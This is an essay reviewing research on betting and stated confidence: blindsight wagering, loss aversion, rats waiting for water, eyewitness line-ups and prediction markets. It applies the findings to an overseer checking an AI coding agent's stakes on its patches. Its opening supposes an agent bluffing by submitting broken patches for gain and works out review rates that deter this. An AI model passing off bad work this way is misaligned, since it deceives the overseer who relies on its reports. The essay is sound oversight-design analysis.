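Suppose a review costs the overseer 5 credits' worth of time and always reveals whether a patch works, and shipping a broken patch costs her 50. She breaks even on reviewing when one in ten of the patches is a bluff, whatever the stake. A higher stake lets her review less often. If an agent gains 20 credits when a bad patch gets through and forfeits its stake when she catches it, a stake of 20 deters bluffing only if she reviews at least half the patches. With a stake of 80, she needs to review only a fifth.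 Bluffs would become more common at high stakes, as in poker, if reviewing became more expensive as the stake rose. This would happen if, for example, the overseer owed the agent a payment equal to its stake whenever she challenged a patch that turned out to work.

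## Laboratory experiments in which people and animals wager on their own answers

Psychologists began asking people to bet on their own answers to measure awareness. Someone can give right answers without knowing that they are right, and questions about confidence may fail to reveal this. Persaud (2009) explains in *Post-decision wagering* that people may have no motive to report exactly how confident they feel, and that "8 out of 10" can mean different things to different people. A bet gives people a motive, and they only need to understand how to place it. The same experiments provide evidence on how well bets predict whether answers are right.

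### Low bets on right answers

Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey introduced *post-decision wagering* in 2007. A participant gives an answer and then bets a small or a large stake on it at even money, winning the stake if the answer is right and losing it if it is wrong. The researchers assumed that someone who is aware of being right will choose the large stake, so they took frequent small bets on right answers as a sign of knowledge without awareness.

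GY, a participant in the experiment by Persaud's team, has blindsight. He is blind in half of his field of view but can still make accurate judgments about things that appear there. He staked 1 or 2 on each judgment. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) reports that he bet high after 48% of his right answers, which Persaud's team considered no better than chance. This figure alone does not show whether his bets separated right answers from wrong ones. They carried no information if he also bet high after 48% of his wrong answers, but if he did so after only 20% of them, his bets were a useful signal, even though he passed up a lot of money by betting low on right answers.

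The second task was artificial grammar learning. People memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR and then learned that a complicated set of rules had produced them. They judged whether new strings obeyed the same rules and staked one or two pounds on each judgment. They did significantly better than chance but often bet low when they were right. *Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) reports that accuracy was 8 percentage points higher on high bets than on low ones, so the bets did predict correctness, though not strongly.

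In the third, the Iowa gambling task, people draw cards from four decks and gradually learn which decks pay best. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether people choose the good decks before they know which ones are good. Persaud's team had people bet on their choices and found that the answer depended on what the experimenter asked them about the decks. According to *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, people started betting well earlier if they had to answer specific questions rather than general ones. The type of question did not affect how early they began to prefer the good decks. Similarly, an overseer who asks an AI agent to explain its confidence before it chooses a stake could change the stake without improving the answer.

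Persaud also describes an experiment by Ted Ruffman and colleagues in which three-year-olds predicted where a character in a story would go, then bet counters that they could exchange for stickers. The children tended to bet high on wrong predictions, even though they looked at the right place. Their bets reflected the false belief they sincerely expressed in words.

### Ignorance or caution

Persaud's team assumed that people who know they are probably right will bet high. Colin Clifford and colleagues pointed out that anyone who is right more than half the time does best by betting high every time. But Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher found that only 2 of more than 100 participants did this, even when encouraged to bet high (cited in Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010, *Measuring consciousness*).

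Schurger and Sher suggested that the cause was *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind losing a sum more than one enjoys winning it. If a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain, the rule for an agent that bears a share k of its losses applies with λ in place of k. A bettor with credence p should choose the high stake only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

If a person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), she needs to be more than 67% sure she is right before she will bet high. A low bet may therefore come from someone who has no idea whether she is right, or from someone who thinks she probably is but does not want to risk the money.

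Fleming and Dolan tested this by changing the size of the high stake while keeping the answering task the same. Thirteen people saw a string of letters very briefly and decided whether it was a word. They then bet either 50 pence or a larger sum, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block of trials. The experimenters paid out on one randomly chosen trial per block, which let them offer large stakes. People recognised words equally well whatever the stakes, but as the high stake grew, they chose it less often after right answers. In the model that best fitted their bets, losses weighed 2.74 times as much as gains on average, and individual values ranged from 1.94 to 4.53. By the formula above, an average participant would need to be about 73% sure before betting high, and the most loss-averse would need to be 82% sure.

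Loss aversion can make people bet high less often without making their bets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was mostly what happened when the letters were easier to see. When the letters were hardest to see, the bets also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The type II d′, a standard measure of this ability, fell from 0.91 when the high stake was £1 to 0.50 when it was £10. These values correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.74 and 0.64 if confidence after right answers and confidence after wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width. Thirteen people is a small sample and the effect appeared at only one level of difficulty, but the result is a reason not to assume that raising the stakes makes bets more informative.

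Persaud replied to Clifford's group that if GY used the same information to answer and to bet, he made the profitable choice when answering but not when betting. Persaud finds this difficult to explain unless GY was unaware of what he knew. Loss aversion is another possible explanation, because GY risked more by raising his stake but not by giving his best guess. Someone who is 65% sure of an answer should give it, but she will bet low on it if she is as loss-averse as Fleming and Dolan's average participant.

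Persaud also suggests that control experiments on the same participant can account for differences in how people value money. For GY, this could mean comparing his bets on the blind side with his bets on the sighted side. But if he is 65% sure on the blind side and 95% sure on the sighted side, the same loss aversion will lead him to bet low on the first and high on the second. The comparison would show that he is less sure on his blind side, not that he is unaware of being right there.

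Dienes and Seth tested directly whether caution affects betting. They had 40 students do the grammar task while betting one or two sweets on their answers, and another 30 do it while saying whether they were guessing or at least somewhat sure. To measure attitudes to risk, they asked most of the students how much they would pay for a lottery ticket. Among those who bet, the more risk-averse students' bets separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The correlation between willingness to take risks and type II d′, a measure of this separation, was 0.52. For spoken confidence, the correlation was −0.28, which could be due to chance.

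They then tested another 30 students in a version where nobody could lose a sweet. Each student judged a string, picked one of two face-down cards, and had to choose whether to win a sweet for being right about the string or for having picked the winning card. Someone who prefers her own answer to a fifty-fifty draw presumably thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. The students' attitudes to risk had no detectable relation to how well these choices tracked accuracy.

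| Method | Answers right | Share of low-confidence choices | Extra accuracy on high-confidence choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet one or two sweets | 65% | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Say "guess" or "sure" | 67% | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Back own answer or a card | 71% | 28% | 17 points |

People were least willing to show confidence when they could lose something by doing so. Their bets were also the weakest guide to accuracy, although the difference between bets and spoken confidence could be due to chance. Dienes and Seth ruled out an advantage of more than 2 points for betting. All three methods were weak guides, with group averages that imply an AUROC of about 0.55 for the bets and just under 0.6 for the other two.

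Real money did not obviously widen the gap in accuracy between high and low bets either. The gap was 8 points with pounds in Persaud's experiment and 10.5 with sweets. Experimenters could instead try to discourage caution. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, they told participants that it was fine to bet high every time and asked them not to always bet low.

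### Bets, ratings and paid probabilities

Yes-or-no measures of confidence are crude, and stakes might predict accuracy better on a finer scale. Sandberg and colleagues briefly showed 36 people one of four shapes and asked which it was. Twelve people then rated how clearly they had seen the shape, twelve rated their confidence in the answer, and twelve bet 5, 10, 15 or 20 imaginary euros on it. At an average display time, each step up the scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.9 for bets, 3.8 for confidence and 6.3 for clarity. Bets and confidence ratings thus predicted accuracy about equally well, and both did worse than clarity ratings.

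Low bets were also a poorer sign of guessing than low ratings. Guessing among four shapes would be right 25% of the time. People who chose the lowest point on the scale were right 28% of the time when they rated clarity, 37% when they rated confidence and 42% when they bet. The bettors rarely used the two middle stakes, so their bets conveyed much less than a four-point scale could. An agent that maximises expected money behaves similarly, staking everything or nothing. Fear of a real loss cannot explain the low bets, because the euros were imaginary, though people may have played as if the money were real.

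Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared three finer methods. They recruited 113 students, who judged which of two circles contained more dots and then indicated their confidence in one of these ways:

- One group gave a rating from 0 to 100, with no payment for its accuracy.
- Another group chose from a list of payments that followed the quadratic scoring rule. One option paid 7.5 cents whether the answer was right or wrong, while the boldest paid 10 cents for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Choosing the boldest option therefore amounted to staking a certain 7.5 cents in order to win 2.5 more.
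- The remaining group used *matching probability*, a version of the random binary choice mechanism that removes the effect of risk aversion.

In this version, each student held a ticket that paid 10 cents if her answer was right. She stated the lowest chance of winning 10 cents that she would accept in exchange for the ticket. The computer picked the chance it offered at random between 40% and 100%.

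Dienes and Seth's choice between an answer and a card is the special case in which the drawn chance of winning is always 50%. With that chance fixed, a participant who is 60% sure would lose nothing by reporting 90%, because she would bet on her answer either way. The experimenter therefore has to vary the chance to get an exact figure.

Students who chose from the payment list took the option corresponding to 50% confidence on about 25% of trials and the one corresponding to 100% on 40%. Students in the other two groups chose these extremes about half as often or less. Risk aversion can explain why students often took the 50% option, which pays the same whether the answer is right or wrong, but it can't explain why they often took the 100% option. Massoni and colleagues suggest that people distort their confidence when they have to translate it into stakes.

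Massoni and colleagues concluded that matching probability was the best method because it produced the distribution of confidence closest to the predictions of a statistical model of perception. The model uses each student's accuracy at each level of difficulty to predict how confident an ideal observer with the same eyesight would be. Matching probability did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods did. The students' AUROCs averaged about 0.66, and they fell short of the model's predictions by 0.07 under matching probability and 0.06 under each of the other methods.

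*In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud, 2016) provides the better evidence on discrimination. It used a perceptual task and a cognitive one, and judged each method by how well the stated beliefs predicted success. Matching probability discriminated best, while the quadratic rule reduced overconfidence. Unpaid reports also did well, and they outperformed the quadratic rule in an earlier working paper on the same kind of comparison, *Subjective beliefs formation and elicitation rules*.

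Matching probability is closer to a stated confidence than to a stake, because the person names a probability and gains by naming it honestly but doesn't choose an amount to lose. Its advantage therefore supports paying for accurate reports and gives little support to reading confidence from the size of a bet. The method may also be biased. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* raises the possibility that people like to bet on themselves, in which case they would demand too high a chance before giving up their own ticket.

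In all these comparisons, different people used different methods. Sandberg and colleagues did this deliberately, so that using one scale would not affect how people used another. This design allows a comparison of the average quality of bets and ratings, but not the added-information test, which needs both from the same person.

### Incentives can sharpen and inflate confidence

Paying people to report their confidence honestly can also change the confidence they report. The University of Amsterdam's *Monetary incentives influence confidence judgements* (2018) describes experiments on this effect by Maël Lebreton and colleagues. In the first, 24 people saw two striped patches and judged which had more contrast. A screen then showed whether they could gain a euro, lose a euro or neither on that trial. They stated their confidence, and matching probability determined the outcome. Because the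 amount appeared after the choice, it could not affect how well people did the visual task.

People's confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones when money was at stake, whether they could gain or lose it. But their confidence was also about 2 percentage points higher when no money was at stake than when they could lose a euro, and higher by about as much again when they could gain a euro. People were overconfident on average, so their calibration was worse when they could gain money and better when they could lose it.

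A second experiment separated the two effects by making payment depend only on whether the answer was right, and no longer on the accuracy of the stated confidence. Discrimination did not improve, but the possible gain still inflated confidence. In a third experiment, confidence was more inflated with a euro at stake than with 10 cents, but discrimination was no better.

*Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* reports four later experiments in which incentives again consistently biased people's reports. Incentives improve discrimination less reliably. In *Reducing cheap talk*, a 2025 study, researchers paid people for accurate predictions of which items they would remember, and discrimination improved slightly at most.

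A shift of 2 points is small, and it would not change the order of the answers if they all carried the same payoff. But it could mislead an overseer who compares confidence across tasks with different rewards. She might take higher confidence on a task with a larger reward as a sign of better work when the agent is only responding to the reward.

### Rats that wait for water

Animals can't report a percentage, so experimenters infer their confidence from what they do. Rhesus monkeys that bet tokens on their perceptual and memory judgments bet more when they were right, according to Dienes and Seth. Waiting time is a finer measure than a token bet because an animal can wait for any length of time. The monkeys that held on to a picture in the hope of water were staking time, and rats can do this too.

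Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained ten rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go to a port on the left or right depending on which odour was stronger. Mixtures near 50:50 were hard to judge, and those near 80:20 were easy. After a correct choice, water arrived between half a second and 8 seconds later. After a wrong choice, no water came, and the rat eventually left to start another trial. The experimenters also withheld the water on 10 to 15% of correct choices to see how long the rat would wait.

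As the seconds pass without water, the rat has more reason to suspect that it chose wrongly. It should leave when the chance of water in the next moment falls below what it could earn by starting again. Lak and colleagues derive the best waiting time as

t = τ ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ)],

where C is the rat's credence that it chose correctly, τ is a constant that sets how quickly water tends to arrive (here 1.5 seconds), and k is the number of rewards per second the rat can expect if it leaves. If k is 0.1, a rat with a credence of 0.6 should wait about 3.2 seconds, and one with a credence of 0.9 about 5.9 seconds.

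Waiting time reflects a rat's credence much as a Kelly stake reflects a gambler's, and it has a similar weakness because it also depends on k. If k falls to 0.05 because trials elsewhere offer less reward, the rat with a credence of 0.6 should wait about 4.4 seconds. An experimenter who did not know that k had fallen would think the rat had become more confident. As long as k stays the same from trial to trial, longer waits still mean higher credence.

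The rats behaved much as the formula predicts. The longer they waited, the more often they had chosen correctly. This held even among trials with the same mixture, so the experimenter could learn something from waiting times that she could not learn from the difficulty of the task. An overseer would want to learn more than difficulty from an agent's stakes too, since she can often see for herself which tasks are hard.

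After correct choices, the rats waited longer when the mixture was easy than when it was hard, but after wrong choices they waited less when it was easy. If they had simply waited longer after smelling an easy mixture, they would have done so after errors too. The pattern makes sense if the rat relies on its own noisy impression of the smell. On an easy trial, only an unusually misleading impression can produce an error, and it will usually fall just on the wrong side of the boundary, so the rat has little confidence in its choice and soon leaves.

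Lak and colleagues next silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) had recorded activity that tracked confidence in odour choices. The rats chose just as accurately as before and waited just as long on average, but they often waited a long time after choosing wrongly (Kepecs, quoted in Medical Xpress, 2014). Silencing the region had disrupted the link between confidence and waiting. Measuring only accuracy and average wait would not have revealed this, so to find such a fault in an AI agent, an overseer has to compare its stakes on right and wrong answers.

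A 2019 study, *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence and learning under uncertainty*, again found that rats' waiting times reflected their confidence, and much more faithfully than their reaction times did. In the odour experiment too, the time rats spent smelling a mixture hardly varied with its difficulty, so it was less informative than the time they risked by waiting after they chose.

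### Payoffs that belong to the subject

The rats drank the water they waited for, and the students ate the sweets or took home the money. Their choices affected them directly, and they had little to gain from persuading the experimenter that they were right. Such experiments can show whether a subject's sense of being right guides what it risks, and how much caution weakens that link. They can't show how the same subject would bet with someone else's money or when rewarded for seeming confident.

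In some experiments, people did not bear all their losses. Dienes and Seth let students who ended in debt pay nothing, so a student who had already lost all her sweets could bet two more without risking a real loss. Sandberg's bettors had no money at risk, yet their bets predicted accuracy about as well as confidence ratings did. People's bets can evidently be informative without the risk of a real loss, though these people had a lifetime's experience of real losses to draw on.

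The subjects also knew the odds. Human bettors usually played at even money, so they had no reason to stake more on an unlikely answer for a higher payout. The rats learned over many trials how long water usually took to arrive. A rat that expected longer delays would have waited longer at every level of confidence. One test for language models, which lets them stand by an answer or decline, borrows from the rats' task, but a model that knows the payoffs only from its prompt has not learned them through repeated trials.

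## Eyewitnesses: confidence, speed and willingness to answer

Eyewitnesses rarely stake anything on their answers, and when they are wrong, someone else suffers the consequences. Mistaken identifications played a part in more than 70% of the 349 convictions that DNA evidence had overturned in the United States by 2016, according to *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017). Psychologists have studied since the 1970s whether a witness's stated confidence shows that she is right. A jury, much like an AI agent's overseer, must decide how far to trust a confident answer that it can't check.

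In a typical photo line-up, the witness looks at six photographs, one of the suspect and five of *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. She can pick the suspect, pick a filler or say the culprit isn't there. In experiments, volunteers watch a staged crime and then see a line-up that either includes the culprit or has an innocent person in his place, so the researchers know which answers are right.

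### How the field changed its mind

Early researchers scored each witness's answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then correlated these scores with the witness's confidence. The correlations mostly fell between 0 and 0.2, and many psychologists and courts concluded that confidence meant little. In 2012, New Jersey still told juries that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy.

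The early studies had pooled witnesses who picked someone with witnesses who picked nobody. In 1995, Siegfried Sporer and colleagues separated the two groups in an analysis of 30 experiments. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41 among *choosers*, the witnesses who picked someone, and noticeably weaker among the others. This may be because picking someone depends on how well one face matches the witness's memory, while rejecting the lineup depends on six faces all failing to match. Courts mostly need to know about choosers, because a witness who picks nobody hasn't identified a suspect.

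Peter Juslin and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that even perfectly calibrated witnesses can produce a low correlation between confidence and accuracy. Under perfect calibration, the correlation equals the standard deviation of confidence divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall share of right answers. Suppose half of the witnesses say they are 60% sure and half say 80%, and both groups are right exactly that often. The correlation is 0.1/0.46, or 0.22. If half say 10% and half say 90%, and both groups are again right that often, it is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The reports in the first case are just as trustworthy as those in the second, but they vary less.

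The low correlation does reflect a real weakness, though, because confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the first group (AUROC 0.62) than in the second (0.90). But a juror who hears one witness say she is 80% sure wants to know how often such witnesses are right, which neither the correlation nor the AUROC measures.

### Accuracy at the top of the scale

Wixted and Wells illustrate the point with invented data on 30 choosers who rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.36.

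| Confidence | Right, among all picks | Right, among picks of the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 4 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 2 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 1 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The AUROC for all 30 picks is 0.70, which is fairly ordinary. Someone who accepted only the picks rated 5 would still be right four times out of five, but she would accept only 4 of the 16 right picks.

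Neil Brewer and Gary Wells found a similar pattern in real data in 2006. The correlations between confidence and accuracy were 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people whom witnesses tried to identify. Yet among witnesses who picked someone, those who were 90 to 100% sure were right 85% of the time, compared with 27% for those who were at most 20% sure.

The last column of the table leaves out picks of fillers, because the police already know that those are wrong. For example, if witnesses make 100 very confident picks, 85 might be of the culprit and 15 might be from line-ups that didn't include him. In fair six-person line-ups, only about one in six of those 15 picks, or 2.5, will be of the innocent suspect. That leaves 87.5 picks that could lead to a prosecution, and 85 of them (97%) are right. Leaving out fillers also raises the accuracy of the least confident picks from 27% to just under 70%.

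Wixted and Wells applied this method to 15 studies that used the same confidence scale. On average, suspects were guilty 97.1% of the time when witnesses picked them with 90 to 100% confidence, and 63.7% of the time when confidence was 0 to 20%. But the 97.1% is partly due to the fillers, because most witnesses who choose wrongly pick a filler, whom police already know to be innocent. An overseer usually has no similar way to catch a coding agent's wrong answers, so the 85% is a better guide to what she can infer from confidence alone.

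Wixted and Wells also limit their claim to line-ups that meet five conditions. The line-up must contain only one suspect, and he must not stand out. The officer must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, must not know who the suspect is, and must record her confidence as soon as she makes her choice. High confidence is much weaker evidence if the suspect stands out. In one experiment, the innocent suspect's photograph was a picture of the culprit with slightly altered hair, skin and features, and very confident picks of a suspect were right only about 70% of the time. In another, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. Confident picks were right about 86% of the time when the line-up was fair, and 66% when only the suspect had the feature.

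### Robberies in Houston

Volunteers in laboratory studies know that their answers won't send anyone to prison. In *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) instead studied 348 line-ups that the Houston police showed to witnesses of real robberies in 2013. The culprits were strangers to the witnesses, and the officers running the line-ups did not know who the suspects were. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

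Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so the researchers used the fillers to estimate how many picks of the suspect were guesses. Their simplest model assumes that a witness either recognises the culprit or doesn't, and that a witness who guesses is equally likely to pick any of the six faces. So for every five guesses that landed on fillers, the model implies that about one more landed on the suspect.

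| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Estimated accuracy of suspect picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 97% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 87% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 64% |

At high confidence, 17 picks of fillers imply that about 3.4 guesses landed on a suspect. Some of those suspects will have been guilty. If half of the line-ups contained the culprit, the model implies that about two of the 71 suspects were innocent. Even if all 3.4 were innocent, the confident picks would still be 95% accurate. At low confidence, the same assumption lowers accuracy from 64% to 28%. The conclusion about confident witnesses therefore depends much less on how often the police had the right suspect than the conclusion about unconfident ones.

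A more detailed model, which lets memory strength vary from face to face, gave an estimate that only 35% of the line-ups contained the culprit. Wixted and colleagues first tried this kind of model on an experiment with 908 people in parks and shopping malls, where the right answers were known. Even without data on which line-ups contained the target, the model reproduced the witnesses' accuracy at each level of confidence.

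Investigators reported other evidence against 85% of the suspects whom witnesses picked, compared with 52% of suspects in line-ups where the witness picked nobody. Among the suspects picked, this share rose with the witness's confidence, but that trend could be due to chance.

### Objections to relying on confident witnesses

Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*, accept that very confident witnesses are highly accurate on average when the procedure is good. They object to applying that average to a single case, because police and jurors often can't know whether the line-up in that case was fair. If an innocent suspect happens to look like the culprit, witnesses will confidently pick the suspect over the fillers, and the Houston method would count those picks as correct.

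Such resemblance is sometimes the reason police suspect someone. They suspected Michael McAlister because he resembled a sketch a victim had helped make. She identified him, and he spent 29 years in prison for an attack by a man who looked strikingly like him. Fillers who matched only her verbal description of the attacker would not have protected him.

Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, tested the Houston data for this kind of bias. Their model fitted the data no better when they allowed innocent suspects to resemble the culprit more than the fillers did. They also compared Houston with a laboratory experiment on 6,230 people that used similar procedures, and found that confident picks of suspects were about 97% accurate in both. These results make a large, general bias in Houston unlikely, but they are weaker evidence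 against bias in a few line-ups. If three more of the 71 confident picks had been of innocent look-alikes, accuracy would have been 93%, and fitting a model to a few hundred line-ups could easily fail to detect those errors.

*Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) criticises some researchers' argument that the witnesses in DNA exoneration cases were unsure when they first saw a line-up and became confident only later. Brandon Garrett had studied the trial records of 161 such cases. In 34 of them, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, but the police had recorded the whole identification in only four. For most of the others, nobody knows how confident the witness was at the start. The exonerations therefore can't show that confident mistakes are rare on a first test.

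Berkowitz and colleagues point out that a witness's memory may change before a line-up. They imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a stranger and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack. The clerk becomes convinced that this man punched him, and then confidently picks the man out of a line-up. They also cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

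Both sides distrust confidence that a witness expresses in court, and both treat low confidence at the first line-up as a warning. They disagree about how much a jury should rely on high confidence when it knows little about the witness or the line-up. I think the critics have the better case here, because an average from well-run line-ups is weak evidence about a line-up whose quality is unknown.

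Bad viewing conditions are a separate worry. In the experiment with 6,230 people, the simulated distance from the culprit ranged from 10 to 210 feet. As the distance grew, people said they were highly confident much less often, which kept their confident picks accurate. The accuracy of those picks fell noticeably only at 210 feet, to 89%. A 2022 study is titled *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship for long, but not moderate distances*. People evidently allow for a harder task when they judge their own memory, but not fully when the task becomes extremely hard.

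### Feedback after the choice

In 1984, Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes before picking Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs as the man who had raped her. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) quote her as saying "Yeah. This is the one," and then "I think this is the guy." After encouragement from the police she became sure, and she identified him confidently at his trial. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 she wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first saw the photographs.

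Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed in 1998 how easily this can happen. They told witnesses who had picked the wrong person something like "Good, you identified the suspect," and then asked how confident they had been when they made the choice. Witnesses who heard the remark remembered being more confident. Most said it hadn't influenced them, but their confidence had risen as much as that of the witnesses who thought it might have. A 2014 analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined many such experiments and found that confirming feedback raised confidence in mistaken picks by about one standard deviation.

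Feedback raises confidence less after right picks than after wrong ones, so it also makes confidence worse at separating the two. A correlation of 0.41 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 if half of the picks are right and confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong picks. If feedback raised confidence by one standard deviation after wrong picks and half as much after right ones, the AUROC would drop to about 0.61.

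An officer running a line-up can influence a witness without meaning to. Lynn Garrioch and Elizabeth Brimacombe (2001) told some of the people running their line-ups that a particular photograph showed the culprit, although he was in none of the photographs. Witnesses who picked the person their administrator expected were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation. The administrators had all followed a script and believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none. This is why researchers want line-ups to be run by an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is and who writes down the witness's confidence before anyone comments on the choice.

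### How quickly witnesses decide

Witnesses tend to make correct identifications faster than mistaken ones. A likely reason is that a familiar face stands out at once, while a witness who recognises nobody compares the photographs and picks the closest match.

*Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, a 2025 study, covered both line-ups and *showups*, in which police show a witness one suspect and ask whether he is the culprit. Correct identifications were faster than false ones in both procedures, but the gap was much larger in line-ups. Speed is a weaker sign of accuracy in showups, perhaps because the witness has no other faces to compare.

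Speed can help predict accuracy even when the witness has already stated her confidence. The 2025 study concluded that speed and confidence together are the best guide to accuracy. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 229 people in which identifications from live showups were more likely to be right when they were both fast and highly confident. Berkowitz and colleagues likewise cite work in which speed, confidence and skill at recognising faces together predicted accuracy better than confidence alone. Speed therefore seems to pass the added-information test, although a witness stakes nothing by answering quickly.

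The value of speed as evidence may also depend on witnesses not knowing they are being timed. A witness who wants to be believed can answer quickly on purpose. She can also exaggerate her confidence, but a court can at least question her about that.

### Answering or holding back

A witness can also show how sure she is by declining to answer. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith studied this choice in 1996 with general-knowledge questions. People first answered every question and rated their confidence. They then went through the questions again and could leave any blank, with a gain for each right answer and a penalty for each wrong one.

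Koriat and Goldsmith found that people were more selective about which questions they answered when the penalty for errors was higher. The answers they gave were more accurate, but they also withheld some correct ones.

People's choices closely followed their confidence ratings, so an observer who had the ratings would have learned little more from seeing which questions they answered. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith used questions that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, and letting people withhold answers improved accuracy much less. A penalty works by making people act on their doubts, so it can't help when they have no doubts about a wrong answer.

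Caution affects whether witnesses choose to answer, just as it affects bets. An article in The Jury Expert on letting witnesses say "don't know" asks readers to imagine winning $10,000 for a right answer to a hard question and losing $10,000 for a wrong one. Most people would rather not answer, it says, and some of them may decline even though they think they are probably right.

Picking a face from a line-up is a much weaker commitment than placing a bet. A witness who picks wrongly may be embarrassed, but the suspect suffers most of the harm. The line-up experiments described here recorded confidence ratings and response times rather than bets, so they can't show whether a stake would separate right picks from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

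Some researchers ask the witness how confident she is that each face in turn is the culprit's, instead of asking her to choose one. Wixted and Wells describe the early results as promising. Like Kelly's gambler, who spreads his money over every outcome, the witness rates every face, so the method also records how strongly she considered the ones she would not have picked.

### Recording and checking an agent's confidence

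An overseer can apply the line-up rules to a coding agent. She should record its stated confidence or its stake as soon as it submits a patch, before it sees test results or a reviewer's comments. If she asks later how sure it was, its answer may reflect what it has learned since. Preferably, whoever asks should not know whether the patch works, because the wording of the question could give that away.

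The overseer should also check the signal on the kind of work she plans to give the agent. Suppose that in her trial, half of all patches work, and 97% of those with the largest stakes do. She then moves the agent to harder bugs, where only one patch in ten works. If it still places its largest stakes on the same share of working patches and the same share of broken ones, only 78% of the patches with the largest stakes will work. Witnesses at long distances partly avoided this problem by being highly confident less often, so she would have to test whether her agent also stakes less on harder bugs.

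## Experts and investors who back their own judgment

Unlike most eyewitnesses, forecasters in a prediction market lose something when they are wrong. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people bet in a market and state how sure they were. Their study is the closest human test of whether bets are a better guide to the truth than stated confidence.

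### Traders who also state a probability

In the market studied, people traded tickets that paid 100 if an event happened, so a ticket's price can be read as a percentage chance. In theory, the price should reflect everything the traders know, because anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies can expect to profit by buying. Asking the traders for their opinions should then add no information.

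The researchers randomly assigned 535 volunteers in a forecasting tournament to the market, which covered 113 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election. Traders had to state a probability from 0 to 100 before the website confirmed an order. They saw the same market prices when they bet and when they stated their beliefs. They could win a place on a leaderboard, but their pay, a $250 gift card, depended only on taking part in at least 25 questions.

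The traders' orders and stated beliefs mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.66. But 16% of orders would have misled an observer about what the trader believed. In these, the trader expected to lose by her own stated belief, for example by buying at 65 when she had put the chance at 45%. This was more common when traders were closing a position (28%) than opening one (13%). Dana and colleagues suggest that some of them were giving up a little expected profit to lock in a gain.

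To compare the two signals, the researchers had to combine many stated beliefs into one forecast, which they did using a formula with settings from an earlier year of the tournament. The formula kept only the most recent fifth of the reports and gave more weight to forecasters with a good record. It then moved the average p away from 50%, to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), so that 70% became 84%. An average of many reports tends to be too close to 50% because each forecaster leaves out what the others know.

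They measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0, for perfect forecasts, to 2. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Whole period | First half of each question | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 | 0.271 | 0.185 |
| Stated beliefs, combined by the formula | 0.210 | 0.232 | 0.191 |
| Average of the two | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.181 |

Over the whole period, the difference in accuracy between prices and combined beliefs could be due to chance. The average of the two was reliably more accurate than the price alone, beating it on 85% of the questions, so the traders' stated beliefs contained information that their trades had not put into the price. It is less clear whether the price contained information that the combined beliefs lacked. Adding the price to them did not improve the overall score, though it seemed to help late in a question's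 trading period and to hurt early on.

Stated beliefs did better than prices mainly when the answer was months away or when few people were trading. This was probably not because the market was missing information from people who had placed an order but found nobody to trade with. When Dana and colleagues added those people's stated beliefs, the forecast did not improve.

The formula for combining stated beliefs also mattered a great deal. A plain average of them all scored 0.283, much worse than the price. Dropping old reports improved this to 0.249, and weighting forecasters by their record improved it to 0.217. A market does some of this weighting automatically, because traders who are often right gain funds and can place larger orders. Stated beliefs caught up with the price only after the researchers used past results to decide whose to trust.

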